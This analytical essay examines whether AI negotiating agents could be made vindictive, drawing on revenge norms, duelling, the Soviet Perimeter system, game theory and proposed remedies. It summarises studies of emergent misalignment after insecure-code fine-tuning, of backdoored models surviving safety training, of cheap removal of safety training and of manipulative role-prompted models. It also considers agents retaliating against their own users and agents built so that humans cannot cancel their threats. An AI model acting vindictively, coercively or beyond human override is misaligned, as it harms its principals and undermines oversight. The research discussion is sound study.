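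Better law enforcement seems to have moved people away from revenge by making it less useful and more likely to lead to prison. This change was slow. Grosjean finds that the influence of Scots-Irish settlement was much stronger at the beginning of the twentieth century than it is today, and that it has declined steadily only since the early 1980s.

### Limiting revenge without abolishing it

Before they had police, many societies limited how much revenge a victim could take. Fon and Parisi, in *Revenge and Retaliation*, compare two such limits. In their model, each party chooses how much harm to inflict, from 0 to 1. The harm a party suffers lowers its payoff by *a* times the square of the amount, and the harm it inflicts raises its payoff by *b* or *c* per unit, depending on how aggressive the party is.

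Let *a* be 10, *b* be 8 for the more aggressive party and *c* be 6 for the other. With no limit, each party gains by inflicting more harm whatever the other does, so both inflict the maximum of 1. The more aggressive party then gets 8 − 10 = −2 and the other gets 6 − 10 = −4. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, since both would get 0 if neither attacked.

The first limit is proportional retaliation, where the victim decides how hard to hit back, but if he inflicts more than he suffered, the original attacker may inflict the excess on him in return. The second is fixed retaliation, as in "an eye for an eye", where the victim may not exceed the original harm. Either way, an attacker suffers as much as he inflicts. If the more aggressive party attacks, he therefore chooses *s* to maximise 8*s* − 10*s*², which gives *s* = 0.4.

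The table shows the payoffs, together with the result if a victim never retaliates.

| Rule | More aggressive party | Less aggressive party | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on revenge | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| More aggressive party attacks, victim never retaliates | 8 | −10 | −2 |
| Proportional retaliation, whoever attacks first | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Fixed retaliation, more aggressive party attacks first | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
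| Fixed retaliation, less aggressive party attacks first | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The second row shows why capping retaliation can be better than abolishing it. If victims give up revenge and nothing else restrains attackers, an attacker inflicts the maximum harm and the victim does worse than with unlimited revenge. A cap still deters attackers while preventing escalation.

The two caps let different parties set the level of harm. Under proportional retaliation, the more aggressive party sets it. If the other attacks at 0.3, the more aggressive party hits back at 0.4 and accepts another 0.1 in return. Under fixed retaliation, whoever attacks first sets the level, so the less aggressive party can keep it at 0.3. This protects him but can also encourage him to attack. If he gained only 3 per unit of harm, he wouldn't start a fight under the proportional rule, because his expected payoff would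 be −0.4. Under the fixed rule, he could attack at 0.15 and gain about 0.2 overall.

The totals are positive only if they include what the parties gain by hurting each other, such as the satisfaction of revenge. A principal who gets nothing from its agent's revenge would count only the harm. Each side then loses 10 with no limit and 1.6 when both inflict 0.4, so a cap removes most of the loss.

The model also leaves out accidents and disagreements over how much harm somebody has done, though Fon and Parisi recognise that both matter in practice. An accidental injury could start a long feud, and earlier work by Parisi suggests that violence could spiral under the proportional rule if the parties disagreed about what response was fair. Fixed retaliation avoids this only if some authority measures the harm and supervises the punishment. In ancient legal systems, the victim or his family eventually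 carried out the punishment before witnesses and an official executioner. The proportional rule needed less supervision, which may be why it came first.

### Duels that neither man wanted

A duel also limited revenge. The two men met once, used agreed weapons, and brought seconds to enforce the rules. The quarrel was supposed to end there, whatever the result.

Alexander Hamilton, the former US Treasury secretary, objected to duelling on religious and moral grounds, and his eldest son had died in a duel in 1801. When Vice President Aaron Burr challenged him in 1804, Hamilton put these objections in writing but accepted anyway, because he thought refusing would destroy his usefulness in public life. Burr killed him, and the duel did lasting damage to Burr's political career.

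Even a man who disliked duelling could be punished by others for refusing a challenge. An American challenger might publicly "post" him as a coward, and a German army officer who refused could lose his commission. Thrasher and Handfield describe social norms as preferences that depend on others having similar preferences. Under such a norm, every gentleman might prefer a world without duels and still accept a challenge, since each expects the others to despise him if he doesn't. This is closer to a stag hunt than to a Prisoner's Dilemma, because nobody would lose standing by refusing if everybody refused.

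Warren Schwartz, Keith Baxter and David Ryan asked in a 1984 article whether duelling gentlemen could have been acting efficiently. One argument that duelling could have been efficient is that it discouraged insults and replaced open-ended feuds with a single fight. The duellists' seconds could also arrange an apology first, so many quarrels ended without a shot.

In 2006, Douglas Allen and Clyde Reed proposed that duels were a screening device. Aristocrats gave each other government posts and credit on trust, so they needed to know who had invested enough in his place in society to be trusted. Only a man with a great deal to lose by exclusion would risk his life to stay in. The test worked better if skill didn't decide the result, which would explain the preference for inaccurate pistols. On this view, duelling declined once professional civil services replaced patronage. The theory explains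 why duelling was confined to the upper classes, but a screening device can benefit the group that uses it and still be wasteful, since a safer test, if one had been available, could have established the same trust without the deaths.

Bans on duelling did little by themselves. English law treated killing in a duel as murder, but juries were reluctant to convict. Changing what it meant to refuse a duel mattered more. After an officer killed his brother-in-law in a duel in 1843, the British army revised its Articles of War to declare it honourable to offer or accept an apology. Duelling in Britain died out within about a decade. Several American states barred duellists from public office. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig has argued that this worked better than ordinary punishment because a gentleman had a duty to serve the public, and could now cite that duty to decline a challenge without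 seeming afraid. Public opinion was also turning against duels at the time, so it is difficult to say how much the rules achieved by themselves.

### Inherited norms and installed ones

Honour norms are only partly comparable to the dispositions of AI agents. People learned these norms from their families and neighbours, and nobody chose them by calculating their benefits. The norms also spread and faded over generations, far more slowly than developers can change an AI model. Historians also have few controlled comparisons. Edgerton's comparison of herding and farming communities is one of the best, but he couldn't assign communities to herding or farming at random.

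Fouka and Schläpfer argue in *Culture Clash* that a reputation for punishing wrongdoers can keep order within a group, but that conflict arises when its members meet a group that relies on a different kind of reputation. This problem may carry over more directly to AI agents, since those from different developers could misread each other in the same way.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is a closer parallel, because an identifiable principal built it for a purpose. An enemy may doubt that survivors would launch missiles when it was too late to save their cities, or may think it can kill the leaders before they order a launch. Perimeter was meant to ensure that the order would still go out.

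The Soviet system entered service in 1985. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from the American analyst Bruce Blair, who described it publicly in 1993, and from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009) gives a detailed account. In a crisis, the leadership could activate the system before an attack. A small crew in a deep bunker would then check whether they had lost contact with their commanders and whether sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If both had happened, the crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

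According to Yarynich, Perimeter was only partly automatic. Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version, known as the Dead Hand, but he said the leadership rejected it. Other former officials have described Perimeter as more automatic, and no outsider has been able to inspect it.

The Soviet leadership feared a sudden strike on Moscow, especially after the United States began deploying Pershing II missiles in West Germany in 1983. With only minutes to decide, a leader might launch in response to a false warning. That September, a Soviet early-warning system reported several incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. Yarynich thought that Perimeter made such moments safer, because a leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if he died could wait to see whether the missiles were real.

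Perimeter could deter the United States only if Americans knew about it, but the Soviet government kept it secret, as the builders of the doomsday machine did in *Dr. Strangelove*. It could still calm Soviet leaders, since only they needed to know about it for that purpose. Secrecy also added a danger, because American planners might have wrongly thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation.

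Nobody can say whether Perimeter benefited the Soviet Union, because nobody attacked and the existing Soviet forces may have been enough to deter an attack. Adoption of such a system by both sides was never really tested either. The United States kept a command aircraft in the air around the clock for almost three decades and had its own rockets for broadcasting launch orders, but it isn't known to have built a system that would take over if its leaders were dead. Two systems like Perimeter would have had the same weakness as two vindictive purchasing agents, because a false reading on one side would have been enough to set off both.

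Russia has not retired Perimeter, its nuclear retaliation system. In 2011, the commander of Russia's missile forces said that it was still in service. Russia could switch it off, but other countries would have no good way to confirm this, so Russia could expect little in return.

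## How easily AI can be made vindictive, and whether developers are doing it

A user can give an AI agent a harsher temperament by adding a sentence to its instructions, whereas the Soviet Union needed years of engineering to build Perimeter. This difference is the main reason to expect AI to start a race towards vindictive dispositions. But the agent may lose that temperament just as easily, or apply it to people its principal never wanted to harm.

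### Changing a model's character

Instructions are the easiest method, and they can have a large effect. In the haggling experiment described earlier, sellers got much higher prices when told to be competitive. Sometimes assigning a role is enough. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Campedelli and others in which language models began to coerce or manipulate after the experimenters gave them roles but didn't tell them how to act.

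However, agents don't always follow their instructions. Some of the freight carriers run by a language model kept negotiating when their assigned persona required them to walk out. A user who relies on instructions may therefore get an agent that sounds implacable but gives in.

Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a trait in a language model by shifting its activations, the lists of numbers it produces as it processes text, in a particular direction. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues found such directions in two small open models for traits including "evil" and sycophancy, and called them persona vectors. Shifting the activations along the "evil" direction made the models' answers more malicious, and shifting them the opposite way made the answers less malicious. Steering a model this way after training could also make it worse at unrelated tasks.

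Fine-tuning, or further training, changes the model itself. In 2025, Sharan Maiya and colleagues trained three small open models on 11 personas, ranging from deeply caring to malevolent. Under prompts designed to make the models drop their personas, the trained ones lasted better than those created by instructions or steering. The models also did about as well as before on standard ability tests. This is the best evidence that a developer could install a hostile character that lasts under pressure, although malevolence isn't the same as vindictiveness and the models were far weaker than today's best.

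Keeping a trained trait within limits is harder. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code. In some answers, it wrote that AI should enslave humanity. The training didn't have this effect when the user in the examples had asked for the same code for a computer security class. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such code, as well as how to write it.

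A firm that trains an agent to punish suppliers who cheat could have the same problem. The firm wants a narrow disposition, but the training examples all show an agent harming people who wrong it, and the model might learn to retaliate against customers, colleagues or the firm itself. Nobody in these studies trained a model on costly revenge, so how far the disposition would spread is unknown.

Anyone who has a model's parameters can also train a disposition out of it. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Removal is harder for someone who doesn't know what to look for. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues showed that a model trained to misbehave only in response to a particular trigger could keep misbehaving after several kinds of standard safety training. A vindictive disposition that appeared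 only after a slight might also survive a developer's attempts to remove it, and a rival inspecting the agent might not find it.

Developers can also make models vindictive by accident. Hammond and colleagues point out that models learn from human writing, which is full of vengefulness. It also contains two common errors that spoil negotiations: assuming that one side's gain must be the other's loss, and judging fairness in one's own favour. They cite work by Fu and colleagues (2023) in which repeated play and self-criticism made language models more aggressive bargainers in a simple game. They also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) in which successful strategies passed from one generation of agents to the next. Populations of Claude agents cooperated 80 to 90% of the time, GPT-4 agents began at about 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%, although the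 models started with similar capabilities and nobody had instructed them to differ in this way.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how their models should behave. In both, the company sets the outer limits, businesses that build products with the model can adjust its behaviour within those limits, and users can adjust it further within what those businesses allow.

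Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that in negotiations Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side but shouldn't represent its interests. Claude should be courteous to other AI agents that are courteous in return, and it can be suspicious of agents that are clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. This is a mild form of reciprocity that doesn't require Claude to accept a loss in order to hurt anybody.

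Businesses can give Claude a persona and instructions without explaining them. Claude should generally follow an instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it, but should give less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm increases. Claude should therefore reject an instruction to sabotage a supplier's systems after a refusal. It should probably follow an instruction to reject any share below $70,000, because firms often set such limits. The vindictive purchasing agent needs only that limit, since it retaliates only by refusing the joint order. A developer would find it hard to forbid such refusals without also stopping its customers from turning down bad deals.

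The honesty requirement could make a tough agent more effective. If other firms think Claude doesn't lie in negotiations, they have more reason to believe the limits it states. Those limits may still be false, because a firm that would accept $40,000 can tell its agent it needs $70,000, and the agent can repeat this in good faith.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Another value is care, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as attending to the circumstances of the people a model's actions affect and following social and professional norms. The update also made following relevant norms a default. A vindictive negotiator would fit badly with this guidance,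 but users can change many of a model's defaults.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the new version keeps the same red lines and essentially the same order of authority. Users can still explicitly override user-level principles, while guidelines are weaker defaults that context alone can override. OpenAI moved its principle on controlling and communicating side effects down to the user level. It also removed much of the language about kindness and loving humanity, which it classed as style guidance. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity isn't a matter of style, and would have given it more authority instead.

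This arrangement dates back to at least early 2025, when OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described most of the document as guidelines that users and developers could override within fixed limits. They can therefore mostly decide how courteous a model is, though a ban on serious harm may be firm.

Both companies also want people to be able to stop their models. Anthropic wants Claude to comply with a genuine request from the company to pause or stop, even if Claude disagrees. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's models must support attempts to oversee, correct or shut them down, and must not delegate tasks they are forbidden to do themselves. An agent that follows these rules couldn't make its revenge irrevocable, or build a more vindictive agent to take revenge that it was forbidden to take itself.

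Anthropic prefers cultivating Claude's judgement to giving it mechanical rules, partly because rigid rules can work badly in unforeseen situations. It keeps absolute rules for a few high-stakes behaviours. This reliance on judgement also makes Claude poorly suited to a vindictive commitment, which depends on the agent not reconsidering when the time comes to carry it out.

These are statements of intent, and a model may not behave as intended. The web version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect its ideals. The document applies to the company's mainline, general-access models, and some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. A document of this kind therefore can't establish what a company builds for a military or a trading firm, and it doesn't bind people who download another developer's model and train it themselves. The published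 policies show that two leading developers intend their general-purpose models to be considerate and easy to stop, while giving customers a lot of freedom to make them tough.

### The argument for a race

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report, raises the possibility of an "arms race" in commitments. It predicts that many companies will offer many kinds of assistant. An assistant that can credibly commit to a course of action is more likely to get its way with other assistants and people, perhaps leaving them worse off. The most successful assistants from the user's point of view will therefore be those that commit "the *fastest* and the *hardest*".

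In the report's example, Rita and Robert disagree about which restaurant to visit, whom to hire or which supplier to use. If Rita's assistant commits first, Robert has fewer options. This matters little if they are friends choosing a restaurant, but much more if they are elected representatives dividing money between schools and social care.

Companies have an incentive to sell such assistants if users prefer the ones that win. The report also warns that assistants devoted to their users could give many people a powerful way to pursue their own interests without the norms and reputational pressures that usually restrain them.

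However, a commitment need not be vindictive. Rita's assistant might commit by booking a table and paying a deposit. Assistants could also use commitments to cooperate, for example by making binding agreements on trade or carbon emissions that are too complicated to negotiate face to face. The report therefore supports expecting companies to compete on their assistants' ability to commit, but concluding that they will do so by making assistants vengeful requires a further step.

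Hammond and colleagues supply part of that step by arguing that competitive training could select for vengefulness and similar traits, particularly if developers judge agents by performance relative to others or give them directly opposed goals. The worked example shows how much this could matter, although they don't use it. We can suppose two vindictive agents clash half the time and compare what each principal earns with its margin over the other.

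| Own agent | Rival's agent | Own payoff | Margin over rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 5 | 0 |
| Vindictive | Plain | 7 | 4 |
| Plain | Vindictive | 3 | −4 |
| Vindictive | Vindictive | 1.5 | 0 |

Against a vindictive agent, a principal that cares about its own payoff would prefer a plain agent, which earns it 3 instead of 1.5. A training process that rewards the margin over the opponent would choose a vindictive agent whether the opponent was plain or vindictive. This would hold even if two vindictive agents were certain to clash and leave each principal with −2, because a loss that both sides share doesn't change the margin. The risk of a clash, which would deter a sensible principal in a game of Chicken, therefore has no effect on this kind of training.

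The effect is strongest when a developer scores agents in head-to-head contests. If the developer instead adds up each agent's earnings against many opponents, an agent that often clashes falls behind those that don't. Hammond and colleagues say research has largely left open whether relative rewards make agents more prone to conflict, so this mechanism is plausible but not yet observed.

They also describe a pressure on users to hand over more control to their agents, because a threat may be credible only if no human can cancel it. A race could therefore involve users giving up their power to intervene, even if nobody made an agent angrier. They warn that coercion with AI-controlled weapons could become more common if states or armed groups could make credible threats tied to complicated demands.

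### Whether easy removal prevents a race

Several objections to the race can be inferred from the earlier models and experiments. The arithmetic used to test them here is also an inference.

One objection is that a disposition a manufacturer can remove in a minute commits it to very little. If the second manufacturer refuses to accept $30,000, the first can tell its agent to stop being vindictive and take an even split. The second manufacturer knows this, so it may refuse.

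But a threat can work even if it probably isn't real. Suppose the second firm thinks there is a 40% chance that the first firm's agent will carry out its threat, and expects an even split otherwise. Holding out gives it a 60% chance of $50,000, worth $30,000 on average, which is just what it would keep if it accepted a demand for $70,000. A 10% chance of retaliation would support a demand for $55,000, and an 80% chance would support one for $90,000. Easy removal reduces what a vindictive agent can extract, but the gain falls to zero only if nobody takes the threat seriously at all.

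This calculation assumes that the two firms agree about the chance of retaliation. If the first firm's agent demands $70,000 and the second firm thinks the chance is only 20%, the second will refuse, and the order will fail if the threat was real. Such mistakes are more likely when dispositions are easy to change, because a firm's past behaviour is then weaker evidence about the agent it is using today.

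It also matters who can remove the disposition. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o from outside OpenAI, so some users of commercial models may be able to train out a trait the developer installed. A user without that access would have to instruct the agent differently, overrule it or switch to another. Even giving new instructions may not be possible, because Anthropic lets a business that builds a product on Claude restrict what its users can change. Within Anthropic's policies, a negotiation service could use such restrictions to offer agents that its clients can't soften halfway through a deal. The service would then resemble the hired agent in Schelling's account, whose employer can no longer call him off. The service could still intervene, so its rivals would have to trust it not to.

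A whole population of agents may be hard to change back even if each agent is easy to change. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* cites research suggesting that a small change in conditions can end cooperation in a society, and that only a larger change in the opposite direction will restore it. In the worked example with a 20% chance of a clash, each user could switch back to a plain agent in a minute, but none would want to do so alone.

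The report uses the stock market crash of May 6, 2010 to illustrate how fast automated systems can trigger reactions in one another. US shares lost a trillion dollars in value within 15 minutes, and many experts blame trading algorithms that reacted to one another. Prices regained most of the loss within another 20 minutes, after an automatic mechanism paused the market. Negotiating agents that updated their dispositions after every lost deal could spread vindictiveness at a similar speed. But recovery might be slower, because pausing the agents wouldn't change what each user would earn by switching back to a non-vindictive one.

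### Developers with customers on both sides

When a developer's model negotiates for both parties, its own customers lose whenever its agents clash. Anthropic's constitution already mentions Claude negotiating for one person against another instance of Claude representing someone else. As the earlier example showed, a provider with 80% of users does better to supply plain agents even if its smaller rival doesn't.

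That restraint weakens when the market is more evenly divided. Suppose three developers each serve a third of users, users meet at random, and two vindictive agents clash 20% of the time when they meet. If all three developers supply plain agents, every user averages 5. A developer that switches to vindictive agents raises its own users' average to about 5.87, because two thirds of the people they meet have plain agents. A second developer can then raise its users' average from 4.33 to 4.73 by switching too. The third does slightly better by keeping plain agents, because its users average 3.67 and would average 3.6 if it switched. But its users can see that the other two developers' users average 4.73, and if enough of them leave to bring its share below 30%, it will switch as well.

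The objection also assumes that a developer is hurt by its customers' losses. A developer that charges per use is paid whether or not the deal succeeds, and it loses revenue only if disappointed customers leave or use the model less. More importantly, the developer may not decide how the agent bargains. If it sells a considerate model but lets each customer set the agent's bargaining limits, its interest in avoiding clashes does little to change what those customers want. It would have to restrict what customers can ask for, and would then risk losing them to a developer that didn't.

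### Harm to the agent's own user

A vindictive agent could also be a bad product, because it could lose its owner money by misreading messages and ruining deals. This alone might not put buyers off. In the example of the two manufacturers, the only firm with a vindictive agent gets $70,000 from each successful deal instead of $50,000, so it still comes out ahead if the agent ruins fewer than about 29% of the deals that would otherwise have gone through.

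The risk is greater if the agent's retaliation does more than end a deal. An agent's own user may well be the person who refuses it most often, by correcting it, canceling its purchases and overruling its plans. Betley and colleagues' results make it less safe to assume that an agent trained to be vindictive would be vindictive only toward outsiders. A single act of revenge against the user's business could cost the user far more than the $20,000 the agent wins on a deal.

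An automated weapon can hit friendly forces even when nobody has made it vindictive. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system, but they trusted it. A state that used an AI agent to guarantee retaliation would run the same risk, and would have to reduce its operators' power to intervene to make the guarantee believable.

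Some of the harm to users would be slower. In the DeepMind report's example, Robert may lose trust in Rita because her assistant keeps getting its way, and neither may realise that the assistant is the cause. Hammond and colleagues add that an agent can earn a reputation for carrying out threats that also harm itself only if it carries some out and escapes punishment afterwards, which they think will often be impractical. Developers also have reputations to protect. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and a product known for revenge would endanger both its maker and its users.

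These drawbacks are a good reason to doubt that companies will openly sell vengeful assistants to the public, but a weaker reason to doubt that they will sell milder versions. Hammond and colleagues accept that a willingness to punish often sustains cooperation, but they call vengefulness a crude tool and suggest that calibrated punishment would probably work better. People evolved anger, which is hard to calibrate, while a developer can at least try to build an agent that refuses exactly the offers its principal wants it to refuse and does no other damage. Such an agent would still be vindictive if it refused at a loss. It would also harm its owner less, be easier to defend as ordinary business practice and be more tempting to copy, so a race is more likely to begin with stubborn purchasing agents than with agents that seem vengeful.

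## What could keep adoption in check

In the worked example, a principal gains 2 by being the only one with a vindictive agent. Two vindictive agents clash with probability q, and each principal loses 7 if they do. A remedy has to change one of these numbers, penalize adoption, or take the choice away. Some changes that sound helpful would leave both principals worse off.

### Penalties and liability

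If a principal has to pay a penalty above 2 for using a vindictive agent, the penalty outweighs the gain from adopting alone, and a plain agent is the best choice whatever the other side does. For the two manufacturers, the penalty would have to exceed the $20,000 that a vindictive agent wins on each deal. If inspectors caught only one such agent in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $200,000.

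A smaller penalty may achieve little. When q is 0.2 and there is no penalty, both principals adopt and average 3.6. A penalty of 1 turns the game into Chicken, and in the symmetric equilibrium each principal adopts 71% of the time. Clashes become about half as common, but the principals average 3.57 after paying their penalties, so only whoever collects the penalties is better off.

Ordinary liability is poorly suited to this problem because courts mostly award damages for harm caused unlawfully. When a vindictive agent gets its way, the deal goes ahead and the other firm can complain only about a bad price. If two vindictive agents ruin a deal, each firm has contributed to the other's loss, so equal claims would cancel out. Liability is more useful against retaliation that goes beyond refusing a deal, such as sabotaging a supplier's systems.

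A penalty also requires some way to tell which agents are vindictive. An agent that rejects any share below $70,000 may be taking revenge for a low offer, or its owner may have a better offer elsewhere. A penalty does harm where vindictive agents stop people from encroaching on each other. In the earlier example of encroachment, switching everyone to plain agents at q = 0.2 would cut each principal's payoff from 3.6 to 3.

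### Restricting which agents people can use

A platform that hosts negotiations can refuse to admit some kinds of agent. *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz) argues for intervening like this, before the agents meet. In its main example, two parties bargain over a contract, and each chooses between an expensive AI model and a cheap one. The second party can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the deal slightly more valuable, but it mainly gives the second party a larger share.

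Without intervention, both parties choose the cheap model and the second party uses the tool. Each gets 3.90, for a total of 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, both still choose the cheap model, but the total rises to 8.47 because the tool costs 0.91 to use and adds only 0.24 to the value of the deal. The rest of the tool's benefit to the second party comes at the first party's expense. A vindictive disposition can be wasteful in the same way, although the tool involves no threats.

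The ban raises the first party's payoff to 4.62 but lowers the second's to 3.85, so the second party would have a small reason to oppose it or to use another platform. Madmon and Tennenholtz also warn that banning legitimate tools can hold back innovation and encourage workarounds.

They then apply the idea to data from bargaining between language models. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models to bargain for them over many kinds of deal. In the only equilibrium, Alice picks Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob picks Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If the platform allows only Google's Gemini models other than Gemini 1.5 Flash, their combined payoff rises by about 11%. But if it also allows Gemini 1.5 Flash, there is a second equilibrium in which Alice and Bob both choose that model and do worse than with no restriction. A regulator would therefore need to know in detail how the permitted agents behave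 with each other.

Vouchers did better in the same data. The platform recommends a model to each person and gives them small vouchers if both follow the recommendation. This raises the combined payoff by about 30%, and the vouchers cost the platform about 10% of the original total. All 13 models remain available. However, the platform has to know the payoffs for every pair of models to choose its recommendations. The models in the data are also old now.

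A promise of payment can sometimes secure cooperation without anyone having to pay. In Myerson's version of the stag hunt, a friendly player who meets an aggressive one gets nothing, but would get 20 by being aggressive too. If somebody guarantees 21 to any friendly player who meets an aggressive one, being friendly is the best choice whatever the other player does. Both are then friendly, and the guarantor never pays. This doesn't work in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because the guarantor would have to pay both players every time to keep them friendly.

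### How restrictions can make manipulation more common

*Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) uses the same collection of games to study what happens when a regulator responds to new models. The regulator chooses the market's rules, such as whether agents can send messages with their offers, and tries to make the results as fair or as efficient as possible. It reconsiders the rules whenever somebody releases a new model.

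In one example from Shapira and colleagues, Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.50, and the market scores a perfect 1.00 for fairness. Alice then releases a new model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it and fairness would drop to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules under which fairness is 0.990 and neither player wants the new model. But Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob gets 0.46. She has gained from releasing a model that nobody uses, which the paper calls a "Poisoned Apple".

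Letting the regulator ban models as well as choose the rules made it easier to manipulate at first. In bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness, Poisoned Apples made up 25.0% of the cases in which a release helped one player and hurt the other. This share rose to 40.6% when the regulator could ban one model. In games where a buyer and seller haggled over a price, it rose from 12.8% to 23.3%. A release could now change which model the regulator banned as well as which rules it chose, and the best ban wasn't always a ban on the new model. The share fell once the regulator could ban many models, because players had few left to threaten with.

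A vindictive agent could plausibly be used as a Poisoned Apple. Its developer might gain from releasing it even if every customer preferred something milder, because a platform might change its rules to keep the agent out of use. A platform could prevent this by committing never to change its rules, but it would then have to tolerate the agent. Shapira and colleagues found that after 43 to 53% of releases, the regulator's existing rules were no longer the best available, so fixed rules could soon become outdated. The regulator in their study knows exactly how every pair of models will behave, which no real regulator does, and they don't claim that anyone has yet manipulated a real market this way.

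### Why cheaper conflict can leave everyone worse off

Another approach is to accept that some agents will be vindictive and reduce the damage when they clash. A platform might cap the harm one agent can do to another, or reopen failed negotiations after a day. In the worked example, either measure lowers L, the loss to each side from a clash.

The effect depends on how many principals were holding back because they feared a clash. As before, each side loses qL on average when qL is below g, and g²/(qL) in the symmetric equilibrium when qL is above g, so the loss is greatest when qL equals g. The table shows the results for q = 0.5 and g = 2.

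| Loss from a clash (L) | Chance that each side adopts | Chance of a clash | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57% | 16% | 3.86 |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 3.00 |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 3.50 |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 4.50 |

Cutting the loss per clash from 7 to 3 makes both principals worse off, because clashes become three times as common. They are better off only if the loss falls below about 2.3. In an equilibrium where one side adopts and the other gives way, nothing is wasted, so a cut that led both to adopt would create a new loss.

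Preventing misunderstandings has the same effect, since only the product of q and L matters. If L stays at 7, cutting q, the chance of a clash, from 50% to 25% lowers the average payoff from 3.86 to 3.25, while cutting it to 10% raises the average to 4.30. Fines for clashing increase L instead. At q = 0.2, a fine of 3 for each side lowers the average from 3.6 to 3, while a fine of 13 raises it to 4, even though the principals pay the fines.

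These figures assume that principals know the odds and adjust to them. If principals instead adopt vindictive dispositions out of habit, or because training rewards beating the opponent, making clashes cheaper saves money and does no harm.

### Reducing the damage without changing the demands

A safe Pareto improvement, an idea Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022, is meant to avoid this trap. It changes how agents bargain so that every party ends up at least as well off, whatever strategy each would have used originally. The parties don't have to agree on what division would be fair or who would have won.

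*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this could work in Chicken, where each player can dare or swerve. One player can also concede, which gives the other player 8 and the conceding player 0. That player would never concede without an agreement. But 8 is more than the total of 6 that the players get when at least one of them swerves, so they can agree to use this option and share the 8.

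The two players sign a binding agreement before the game. Each will write down "dare" or "swerve", and the agreement then determines how they both act and who pays whom. If only one writes "dare", for example, the player who is able to concede does so, and they split the 8, with 5 going to whoever wrote "dare" and 3 to the other. If both write "dare", they clash only five times in 12 and otherwise both swerve. The table compares this agreement with just making the clash less harmful.

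| | Original game | Only the clash is cheaper | Safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each | −2 each |
| One dares | 5 and 1 | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 3 each | 4 each |
| Chance that each dares in the symmetric equilibrium | 17% | 40% | 17% |
| Average payoff | 2.67 | 2.20 | 3.83 |

If a clash does less harm but nothing else changes, players dare more often and end up worse off. The agreement instead halves every original payoff and adds 2.5. The differences between payoffs stay in the same proportion, so each player has as much reason to dare as before.

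The agreement works only if there is a surplus to share, in this case the proceeds of conceding. When there is none, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling the right to the losses. Before choosing their agents, the two manufacturers would agree that if the talks fail, they will place the joint order anyway and give the whole $100,000 saving to an outside investor. Each firm would still get nothing from failed talks, so the agents would have the same reasons to hold out or give way. But the investor would pay for the chance of receiving the money. If the investor expects one negotiation in five to fail, this right is worth $20,000. Sharing that payment would raise the average for two firms with vindictive agents from $40,000 each to $50,000, as much as they had with plain agents.

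The investor profits when talks fail, so it must have no way to influence them. The firms also mustn't learn the price until the talks are over, because it would reveal how likely the investor thought a breakdown was. If the firms could choose their agents before the price was set, they would have a reason to choose ones that clashed often, because this would raise the price.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested several kinds of safe Pareto improvement on random games of seven sizes, 50,000 of each. Improvements were much more common, and larger, when players could pay each other. But payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because there were more ways to divide the gains. So the players can end up in a new dispute like the one they were trying to avoid.

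### What has to hold for agents to accept

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, describes a version for agents that can read each other's programs. Each program keeps its original demand. If the demands conflict and both programs propose the same less damaging outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they act as they originally would have. In one form, two AIs that fail to agree simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting.

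An agent may still refuse to take part because it fears that the other side will demand more once conflict is less dangerous. In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that could prevent this. Participation independence means that an agent makes the same demand whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme. The stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, means that the agent demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that the counterpart wouldn't join. For example, an agent might demand 60% from everyone but have settled on that figure only because it expected most counterparts to join. It would meet the first condition but not the second.

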